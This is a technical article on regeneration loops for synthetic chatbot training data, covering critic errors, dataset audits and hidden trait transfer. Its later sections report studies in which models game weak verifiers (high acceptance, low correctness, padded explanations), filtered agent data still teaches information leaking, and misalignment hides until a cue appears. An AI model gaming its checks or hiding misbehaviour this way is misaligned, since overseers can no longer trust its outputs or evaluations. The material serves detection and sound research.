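*Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026) describes a project that generates invented posts about disasters. Each rejected post goes back into the prompt with the reasons for its rejection, so the prompt for the fourth attempt contains three rejected posts and three sets of reasons. A chatbot trained on that prompt would learn to respond well after seeing failed attempts and criticism, which it will never see when talking to users. The training example should contain only the conversation as the user would see it and the accepted response, with the rejected attempts and the reasons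 kept in the log.

Developers need to decide whether stored examples should include any special instructions given to the generator. In later rounds of building Llama 3, Meta added instructions that steered the generator's tone and formatting, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Keeping such an instruction in the example teaches the chatbot to follow it, while removing it teaches the chatbot to respond that way by default.

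Deleting the feedback leaves any traces of it in the response. *SYNDICOM* (2023), a project on repairing faulty dialogue, told the model to begin each rewrite with "Improved Response:". A program can remove a fixed label like that, but not every apology or "here is a clearer version". Comparing regenerated responses with those that passed first time can help find these less predictable phrases. If "To clarify" opens 4% of the regenerated responses and 0.3% of the rest, the phrase is probably a reply to the critic.

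### Accepted responses alone, or pairs

Fine-tuning on accepted responses makes the chatbot more likely to write similar ones, but it doesn't show the chatbot what to avoid. A loop with retries also produces rejected responses, so it can store pairs of a rejected and an accepted response to the same conversation. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) used such pairs to teach a chatbot to avoid a forbidden topic. A model rewrote the last message of each dialogue to leave out the topic, and the original and the rewrite became a pair.

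The usual method for training on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where this training would end if it ran to its ideal solution. For a given prompt, the trained chatbot would give response $y$ with a probability proportional to

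$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chatbot's probability of $y$ before training, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of $y$ among accepted and rejected responses, and $\beta$ controls how close the chatbot must stay to its earlier behaviour.

The formula shows why traces of the retry do more harm in pairs. Suppose responses with an apology are twice as common among accepted responses as among rejected ones. Their weight doubles when $\beta$ is 1, but grows 1,024-fold when $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026). Real training stops far short of that; the Index developers went through their pairs only once. The derivation also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, which a draft and its rewrite are not. Even so, training on pairs teaches every consistent difference between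 the two sides, whether or not the critic asked for it. In the diesel example, only the accepted version promises that insurance will pay, so that promise counts as part of the improvement.

The rejected responses also include more of the critic's mistakes. In the invented accuracy table, 15 of the 237 accepted responses (6%) were bad, while 18 of the 63 rejected responses (29%) were good. Pairs built from those rejected responses would often teach the chatbot to avoid a good response.

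It is unclear how much this matters. Pan and colleagues found that better accepted responses consistently helped, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. They also show that a simplified form of DPO, with fixed accepted responses and fresh rejected ones from the current model, amounts to fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The Index developers found pairs of accepted and rejected responses useful for teaching limits such as a maximum length. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that pairs did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, possibly because many rejected responses had met some of the instructions. Training on accepted responses alone is the safer default, though pairs make most sense where a failure is easy to identify, such as a response that runs over a word limit.

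### One changed turn changes the rest

In a dialogue, the user replies to whichever response the loop accepts. Suppose the loop rejects a first attempt that recommends a regular bedtime to Amira, the nurse from the earlier example, and accepts a second that asks when she usually sleeps. She says she works nights, and the next three turns are about blackout curtains and caffeine. None of this would have followed from the first attempt.

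The first attempt therefore can't replace the second in the stored dialogue, because Amira's reply would then answer a question that isn't in the dialogue. A pair can include only the conversation up to that point and the two versions of the next message, so it can't show which version would have led to the better conversation.

An error spreads the same way. If the accepted response begins "Since you work nights", Amira may confirm it. Every later turn can then use the fact legitimately, so a critic that checks them will find nothing wrong. Anyone who removes the faulty turn must also remove or regenerate everything after it. If a failed response stays in the dialogue as context, developers can at least exclude it from the text the chatbot learns to imitate.

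### Which prompts disappear

Discarding responses that never pass also discards their prompts, and those prompts aren't a random sample. This invented example starts with 10,000 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Before | Yield | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 5,000 | 99% | 4,950 | 50% | 55% |
| Everyday advice | 3,000 | 95% | 2,850 | 30% | 32% |
| Medical questions | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 10% | 7% |
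| Long requests with many parts | 600 | 50% | 300 | 6% | 3% |
| Messages in a regional or ethnic dialect | 400 | 75% | 300 | 4% | 3% |
| All | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 100% | 100% |

The overall yield is 90%, but half of the long requests were left out of the training set. Medical questions and long requests made up 16% of the prompts but 70% of those left out.

Long requests fail more often because each requirement adds a small chance of failure, as each message does in a dialogue. Ambiguous requests can fail because the generator and the critic interpret them differently, in which case another attempt doesn't help.

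The clearest measurements for hard prompts come from mathematics. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used training set whose developers had generated several solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection, but 51.1% of them had no new solution in the set, and the group supplied only 10.5% of the kept solutions. Most of the missing problems were probably solvable, since a maths model with 7 billion parameters found a correct answer to 90% of a sample of test problems when given more than 100 attempts at each.

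A critic can also be less reliable for some users. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same prompts and responses in mainstream English and in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 were less accurate at identifying the preferred response in African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but scored a response that disclosed the PIN higher when the same question was in African American Language.

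The 17 models also gave lower scores to responses that a program had translated into African American Language. Only six models scored the mainstream version higher when the texts were written by people, so awkward translations may explain part of the first result. A newer study, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), used texts by real speakers and found that all six chatbots it tested favoured standard English, even when the user wrote in the dialect. Retries could keep this bias from showing up in a count of discarded prompts, because the user's message would stay in the dataset while the generator learned to answer it in standard English.

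### A measured case from German law

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports the make-up of its data before and after filtering, which few projects publish. A model wrote questions and answers about German statutes at four levels of difficulty, and a GPT-4 reviewer removed items that were vague, unsupported by the statute or redundant, keeping 23,905 of 31,777. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

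| Level | Before | Kept | Share kept | Share of set, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what a provision says | 12,048 | 9,993 | 83% | 38%, then 42% |
| 2: a client's question | 12,194 | 8,986 | 74% | 38%, then 38% |
| 3: applying a provision to a scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63% | 22%, then 19% |
| 4: combining several provisions | 441 | 441 | 100% | 1.4%, then 1.8% |

The two lower levels supplied 76% of the candidates but only 67% of the rejected items, so their candidates were rejected less often than those from the higher levels. Bashir and colleagues nevertheless write that rejections were concentrated in the lower levels. Level 3 had the highest rejection rate, at 37%. Every level 4 candidate passed, but this result is hard to interpret because the published review prompt covers a single clause and level 4 questions need several.

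The shift is modest, and some of the rejected items were near-duplicates that added no variety. Training on the final dataset raised a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about the German Civil Code from 36.8% to 76.4%. But nobody trained a model on the unfiltered data, so the result doesn't show whether the filter helped.

Reporting only the make-up of the final set is much less informative than also reporting what was rejected. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a judge that kept 2,871 examples and found errors in 1,542. It reports that the retained examples span several fields but doesn't give the same breakdown for the rejected ones, so readers can't tell whether one field lost far more than another.

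### Variety within what remains

Responses can become more alike even if every type of prompt keeps its share of the dataset. No published study appears to measure the variety of a dialogue dataset before and after a critic loop. The nearest evidence is from *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), which ran human and model-written social media comments through standard quality filters for training text. The filters favoured structured, informative writing and under-represented ordinary social talk. A critic that scores "value", as in the proactive-chatbot study, could easily have the same bias.

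Measuring variety as well as validity can counter this. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, generate requests for software functions, such as looking up a share price. Ordinary generation keeps returning to a few famous companies and stock phrases. Their method generates several candidates, removes the invalid ones, and ranks the rest by how much each would add to the variety of the set:

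$$D(c; E) = \tilde D(E \cup \{c\}) - \tilde D(E),$$

where $E$ is the set so far, $c$ is the candidate and $\tilde D$ is a measure of variety. If $\tilde D$ counts distinct words and the set contains only "How much is Apple stock worth?", then "How much is Intel stock worth?" adds one word and "Has Intel fallen since Monday?" adds five.

The resulting examples were correct about as often as those from two established methods, and more varied on most measures. Models trained on them scored about 7 percentage points higher on a public benchmark than models trained on equally large sets from the other methods. The three methods differ in more than variety, so variety may not explain the whole gain. When the researchers varied the inputs of every function in multi-step examples, implausible combinations became too common, so they went back to varying the inputs of one function per example.

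### Quotas, repair and separate reports

A quota fixes each group's share of the dataset. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a common approach is to cluster similar examples and select some from each cluster. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested a method that matches each cluster's share of the selection to its share of the full data. For small selections from varied data, this method beat every other method tested, including those that favoured difficult examples.

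In the 10,000-prompt example, restoring medical questions to 10% of a 9,000-response dataset would take 900 medical responses. Developers could fill that quota by lowering the threshold, but this would admit worse medical advice. They could instead keep the threshold and collect 1,500 medical prompts, which would produce 900 responses at the same 60% yield, though the prompts that pass may still be the easier ones.

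Another way to fill the quota is to make more attempts at hard prompts. Tong and colleagues sampled solutions until every problem had the same number of correct ones, or until harder problems had more, and capped the attempts for problems the model could not solve. Models trained on this data outperformed models trained on the same amount of ordinary filtered data. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly allows 2, 10 and then 100 attempts as problems get harder. But both projects could check answers against a key. When a fallible critic does the checking, responses that pass only after many attempts are the most often bad, so extra attempts at hard prompts would fill the quota with the critic's mistakes.

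Repair can recover material that a filter would throw away, as ToolLoop's retries did for function calls. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to old training sets in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*. They built 54,888 new items from 123,786 low-scoring ones by combining pairs, checking each result against a list of conditions, and sending failures back with a fixed repair instruction for each unmet condition. Replacing simple merging with this procedure raised one model's average benchmark score from 45.6 to 52.2 and another's from 51.9 to 57.4. Training on the new items also gave better results than training on the full collection of about 300,000.

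GPT-4o-mini wrote the new items, so part of the gain may come from its knowledge rather than from the discarded material. A manual check also found some answers that were unfaithful to their sources. Repair left some material out too, because the procedure excluded items that depended on their format, such as tables and program code. But rewriting real messages produces more varied data than inventing new ones. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a cleaned-up set of real posts was slightly more varied than the original and far more varied than a set of synthetic conversations.

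Whatever the remedy, developers should report yield and precision separately for each group. A random sample of 300 accepted responses from the invented dataset would contain only about ten long requests, too few to estimate that group's precision usefully. Labelling 60 accepted responses from each of the five groups takes the same effort and gives a rough but usable estimate for each.

### Leaving hard cases for later

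The proactive-chatbot study deliberately leaves out hard cases because models may learn better if they start with easy ones. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models to control robots, samples several answers to each task and leaves out tasks where every answer is wrong, because these tasks are beyond the model's current ability and likely to introduce faulty examples. It also limits tasks where every answer is right, since the model has little left to learn from them.

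This is a good argument for postponing hard prompts, but not for dropping them permanently. The developers need to keep a list of the prompts they set aside and retry them in a later round with a better generator.

### Repeated rounds

In many projects, the trained chatbot generates the next round of responses. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from its latest model, kept the one a reward model scored highest, and trained again.

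The two possible explanations for the proactive-chatbot study's falling regeneration rate imply very different datasets. Suppose that study's critic had the same error rates as the invented accuracy critic. If the first-time pass rate rose from 62.3% to 76.8% entirely because responses improved, precision on first attempts (the share of accepted responses that were good) rose from 82% to 92%. If the share of good responses stayed the same and the chatbot only learned to write bad ones that the critic would accept, precision fell from 82% to 67%.

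Both things can happen in sequence. Suppose 60% of a generator's responses are good, 30% have faults that the critic always notices and 10% have faults that it never notices. The critic passes 92.5% of the good ones. After each round, a new chatbot reproduces the mix of accepted responses exactly. With no retries, I calculate:

| Round | Responses the critic rejects | Accepted responses that are good |
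|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 84% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 80% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 73% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 56% |

The first round of training raises the share of good responses from 60% to 85%. After that, the visible faults are gone and every response the critic rejects is a good one. Responses with hidden faults slowly displace the good ones while the rejection rate keeps falling.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a similar result for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers $\theta^\star$ from noisy data. The verifier uses its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts only synthetic data points close to what $\theta_c$ predicts. One round of filtering and retraining makes the model's estimate less noisy but pulls it towards $\theta_c$, so it helps if the verifier is accurate enough. Over many rounds, with growing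 amounts of accepted data, the model's estimate converges to $\theta_c$ however strict the verifier is, though a stricter verifier makes this happen sooner.

For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's belief is 9.5 and the model's first estimate is 11. If each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to 9.5, the estimates are 11, 10.55, 10.24, 10.01, 9.86 and so on, approaching 9.5. The error falls almost to zero in three rounds and then grows towards 0.5. Someone who saw only the first three rounds would expect the fourth to reduce the error again.

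Experiments with more complex models match the early part of this account. A small language model that summarised news improved over several rounds of filtered retraining and then levelled off, while the same model without a filter made no real progress. The filter compared each summary with one written by a person, which is a better guide than most critics have. An image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits also improved and levelled off, but with a weak verifier it levelled off early or got worse. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because digits that were easy to draw would otherwise have dominated the selection.

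### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

The most dramatic results come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each accepted response and updates it many times on its own newest output. The same mechanism operates in a regeneration loop, since both methods train on whatever responses pass. But a few rounds of filtering and fine-tuning put less pressure on the model, so the numbers from reinforcement learning don't transfer to a regeneration loop.

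In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task to provoke the problem. A small model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong, and earlier training had shown the model how to copy the hint. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct.

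They also prove that the verifier's record alone can't show whether it accepted wrong responses. Two worlds can have the same verifier and the same verdicts, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The model receives the same rewards in both, so it writes the same responses with the same probabilities, and no program that reads only the record can distinguish the two worlds. The same argument applies to the log of a regeneration loop.

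True labels from an outside source can distinguish the two worlds. When the researchers audited a quarter of accepted responses and used the labels to push the model away from the errors, 95.2% of responses were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used far fewer true answers. They had a 4-billion-parameter model solve grade-school maths problems, and rewarded it according to the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" about its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, as the solutions filled up with empty assurances that they were correct. Averaging four different evaluators didn't prevent this. Showing the evaluator the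 true answer on 10% of problems kept accuracy stable, and 1% was nearly enough.

The kind of mistake a verifier makes also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked an action. One verifier checked whether the stated reasons were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the explanations' true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier raised true quality to 0.871. Random verifier errors only weakened the learning, and a language-model judge did no measurable harm.

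Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. Together with a short trial run, these checks predicted the type of failure but not its size. Developers of a chatbot loop could use the padding tests for length bias in the same way.

Developers could also include some prompts with known answers in every round, and stop if the critic's pass rate rises while accuracy on those prompts doesn't. This works for arithmetic and for facts about diesel engines. There is no answer key for whether a reply is interesting, so people have to rate a fresh sample for that in each round.

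## Checking the finished dataset and the trained model

Rating a fresh sample in every round shows whether the loop is drifting. Once collection ends, the dataset needs a separate audit, because quotas, repairs and deletions may have changed it since the last round. The audit begins with people reading responses and ends with tests of the trained chatbot, because the chatbot can learn traits that no reader would find in the data.

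### Grading a blind sample

The graders shouldn't see the critic's scores or reasons, or how many attempts a response took. A grader who knows that a response scored 9 for accuracy may look less carefully for errors. Mixing in some rejected responses also stops graders from assuming that every response has passed.

If graders find no faults in 300 responses drawn at random, the fault rate is probably below 1%. With a fault rate of $p$, the chance of drawing 300 responses without a fault is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

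$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

If a random sample of $n$ responses contains no faults, developers can say with 95% confidence that the dataset's fault rate is at most about $3/n$, because any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean responses. Even a fault rate just under 1% leaves almost 10,000 faulty responses in a dataset of a million.

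The same reasoning gives a limit when graders do find faults:

| Faults found in 300 responses | Observed rate | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 18 | 6% | 8.8% |

The last row shows what developers should expect from the invented accuracy critic, whose accepted responses were 94% good. If graders found no bad responses in a sample of those, developers would have reason to check the graders.

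The limit is too low if graders miss faults. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people working alone found the planted flaw in 27% of misleading summaries. Graders with that detection rate could find nothing in 300 responses even if 3.5% of the dataset were faulty. Developers can measure the detection rate by adding a few dozen responses with known faults to the sample.

Responses from the same dialogue tend to share mistakes, so 300 responses from 60 dialogues contain less information than 300 responses from different dialogues. It is better to grade one response per dialogue and show the grader the conversation that precedes it.

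Responses that passed late deserve more than their share of the sample, since they are more often bad. In an invented dataset of 100,000 responses, 90,000 passed on the first attempt and 10,000 passed later. Graders read 200 of the early passes and find 6 faults (3%), then read 100 of the late passes and find 20 (20%). The fault rate for the dataset is

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 4.7\%.$$

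Late passes make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the dataset, so dividing all 26 faults by 300 would give the wrong fault rate for the dataset, 8.7%.

The larger sample narrows the margin of error on the late passes to about 8 percentage points. An ordinary random sample would include only about 30 of them, and the margin would be 14 points. The developers can then decide whether to keep the late passes. Dropping them all would cut the fault rate to 3%, but it would also remove many of the hard prompts that the retries had kept in the dataset.

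### Correcting a second critic's pass rate

People can grade a few hundred responses, but a second critic can score the whole dataset and report a pass rate for every type of prompt. That pass rate is biased because the critic makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The share of accepted responses that are good is $\theta = (P-b)/(a-b)$, where $P$ is the second critic's pass rate and $a$ and $b$ are its chances of passing a good and a bad response. The same formula earlier gave the generator's share of good responses.

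Lee and colleagues illustrate the bias with a critic that has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. If 75% of responses are good, the critic's two kinds of error cancel out and the raw pass rate equals the true share of good responses. The raw rate is too high if fewer responses are good and too low if more are.

Suppose this critic scores 10,000 accepted responses and passes 84%. The corrected share is

$$\theta = \frac{0.84-0.30}{0.90-0.30} = 0.90,$$

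so about 90% of the responses are good, 6 points more than the raw rate suggests.

The estimate also needs a margin of error. If the values of $a$ and $b$ come from 200 good and 100 bad responses labelled by hand, the interval in Lee and colleagues' paper runs from 84% to 97%. Scoring more responses would barely narrow it, because uncertainty about $a$ accounts for 92% of the variance. Labelling more good responses would help more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each type first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between good and bad responses.

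The correction isn't always worth making. If people graded 300 randomly chosen accepted responses and 90% were good, the margin would be about 3.4 points, half the one above. The correction is useful when developers have already measured the critic and want to apply it to many batches or groups. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of points from different peer reviewers.

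The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, which is doubtful here because every bad response in the dataset has already passed one critic and may be unusually hard to detect. If the second critic passes 30% of ordinary bad responses but 60% of these, the corrected share in the example falls from 90% to 80%. The bad responses used to measure $b$ should therefore come from the accepted set, but a good dataset contains few of them. At 94% precision, people would have to read almost 1,700 accepted responses to find 100 bad ones.

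A weak critic can make the correction useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable as the denominator shrinks. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, a one-point error in the pass rate shifts the estimate by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a critic of multi-turn agents in commercial use that detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. When such a critic reports almost no faults, developers still know very little about how many there are.

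### Controls that show what the loop added

A dataset can pass these checks without the loop deserving any credit, because the generator might have produced equally useful data with less work. To find out, developers can train copies of the same model on different datasets:

| Training data | What a comparison with the full loop measures |
|---|---|
| First attempts, unscored | The effect of the whole loop |
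| First attempts, scored once, with failures discarded | The effect of retries |
| Fresh draws without feedback, at the same total cost | The effect of the critic's reasons |

Wang and colleagues' ablation of the proactive chatbot included the unfiltered-data control but not the other two, so the value of the retries remained unclear.

The datasets being compared should be the same size. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of editing 1,000 chat conversations before training. Deleting half of the conversations at random produced more misaligned answers than any other option, including no editing, on three of the four models they tested. Comparing a small filtered dataset with a large unfiltered one therefore mixes the effect of filtering with the effect of dataset size.

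Developers who discard failures need to start with more prompts to reach the same dataset size. The resulting dataset will still contain fewer hard prompts than the one from the full loop, so the two differ in their prompts as well as their responses. A second comparison, limited to the prompts that both methods kept, can show how much of the difference comes from the responses.

A fair comparison of fresh draws and retries with feedback also has to match the number of tokens they use. Suppose a fresh draw and its critic call use 2,000 tokens, while a retry with feedback uses 3,000 because the generator has to read the failed response and the critic's reasons. Two retries then use as many tokens as three fresh draws. Since most prompts pass before the cap, developers should match the total tokens used over the whole dataset, not just the caps.

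Judges who had no part in collecting the data, preferably people, should compare the trained chatbots. Small differences take many comparisons to detect. If people prefer one chatbot 60% of the time, about 190 blind comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 780. An independent critic can make most of these comparisons, but it should come from a different company than the critic used in collection and use its own rubric, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors.

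Running all of these controls means training four chatbots, ideally several times each. A pilot with a few thousand examples per dataset is a reasonable compromise, though it could miss effects that appear only with the full datasets.

### Subliminal learning

Grading and controls both rest on the assumption that a dataset's effects come from what its responses contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this isn't always true. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed outputs containing anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl, even though it had never seen the instruction. This effect is called subliminal learning.

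The filter was strict, removing 23% to 38% of the number data according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the effect also extended beyond a single answer, with a similar student mentioning owls in answers to everyday questions. Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of transfer through program code and written reasoning. They also found that a misaligned teacher passed on its harmful tendencies.

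The original explanation requires the two models to start from the same weights. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta$, and let $J$ describe how outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

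$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, so training the student to match the teacher on any prompts, even number sequences, moves it towards the teacher's change or leaves it where it was. This guarantee holds only if the two models start from the same weights.

Later experiments mostly support the condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between unrelated models, but it was far weaker. They counted how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control. The controls were trained on number sequences from a teacher without the preference. Most of their models were from the small Pythia family.

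| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all weights trained, so LoRA isn't strictly required. More importantly for testing, Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). In one of their runs, a student mentioned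 wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training data, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary answers to instructions, which are closer to chatbot data than number sequences are. A teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated prompts. Training a student model on those answers improved its letter counting, though the student remained far less accurate than the teacher.

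A regeneration loop often meets the condition that the models be closely related, because developers use the chatbot they are training, or an earlier version of it, as the generator. If the two are identical, the generator has no hidden trait to pass on. The risk comes from anything that makes the generator different, such as earlier fine-tuning or the instructions Meta used to steer tone. Removing such an instruction from the stored examples doesn't necessarily remove its influence on the responses.

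### Traits that pass through the critic's choices

The critic writes none of the text in the dataset, but its choices could also pass a trait to the trained model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote number sequences and a judge biased towards one animal chose between them. After training on the choices, the student's preference moved towards that animal. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weak for pandas, and it sometimes grew in a second round. The experiment isolated the judge's bias by comparing its scores with those of a neutral judge. An ordinary critic's choices would mix such a bias with much larger influences.

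Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left those influences in. Each student learned only from a judge's scores on the student's own outputs. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, the student's preference moved measurably towards the animal the judge favoured. The shifts were small: a typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and several had no measurable effect on which animal the student chose. When Kim and Choi instead used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

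They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is another reason to choose a critic unrelated to the generator. The models they tested had 1 to 2 billion parameters, though, so transfer could still occur in larger ones.

### When removing the bad parts isn't enough

Using different model families offers less protection when the training data consist of ordinary language. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues on what they call phantom transfer, in which a bias passed from one model family to another through short answers to general questions, after filters had removed every explicit reference to the bias.

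Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested whether a harmful tendency could survive the same kind of cleaning. The training data were about 1,000 invented records of AI agents doing office and computing tasks. In one version, the agents sometimes harmed other programs, for example by shutting them down. In a second version, a language model had removed those actions. A third contained the same kinds of task but was harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each version and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario, with 1,000 attempts per model:

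| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use data | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful actions left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the tendency was spread throughout the records, perhaps in the choice and order of steps. The published check covers only tool names, so the filter may also have missed some other trace.

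Records that were harmless from the start (the middle row) still accounted for more than half of the increase, as calculated from the table. With the same tasks and instructions, records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a leaking rate of 11.0%, compared with 15.5% for those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude also judged the test, so Dixit repeated the scoring with Gemini and found a similar gap.

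These results come from one model and one prompt per scenario, and the study involved agents' actions, not conversation. The change was also narrow, since several other tests for deceptive behaviour found none in any of the models. Still, the results suggest a cautious rule for the loop. If a generator's instructions or fine-tuning turn out to be faulty, developers should regenerate the affected dialogues from the beginning, because deleting the visibly bad turns may leave the tendency in place.

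Some hidden biases may be detectable in the dataset as a whole. Jürß and Liò turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the average embedding of reference models' answers to the same question. They then average the differences over all $N$ answers:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i - r_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and $r_i$ is the reference average for its question. A slight lean towards one topic is invisible in a single answer but adds up over thousands. The final step is to look for the words whose embeddings are closest to $s$.

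When the reference was an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the answers, the 20 closest words included one related to the hidden bias in 97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. With other models as the reference, the rates were 57% and 11%. Developers of a regeneration loop usually have the original generator, so they could use the more accurate version. But every answer in these datasets came from a biased model, and each dataset had only one bias. The method identifies a topic but not whether the answers favour or oppose it.

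### Models that pass standard tests

The trained chatbot can also have faults that appear only in certain contexts. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that mixing good examples into the training data, which had seemed to prevent the effect, could hide it instead.

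Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code, then asked them a standard set of open questions. Even when up to 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer like code, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

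The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful recipes, all for fish dishes. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, and its score on a truthfulness test didn't fall. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

The sampling arithmetic for datasets also applies here. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of the eight general questions. Finding no faults in those 800 answers would put the fault rate for those eight questions below 0.4% with 95% confidence, but it would not establish the rate for other topics, such as fishing trips.

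Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations didn't fully repair models that had learned from insecure code, which still gave misaligned answers to code-like prompts. But in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026), a similar repair brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts. The studies used different models and data, and a model with low average misalignment on broad prompts could still fail when a prompt contains a particular cue.

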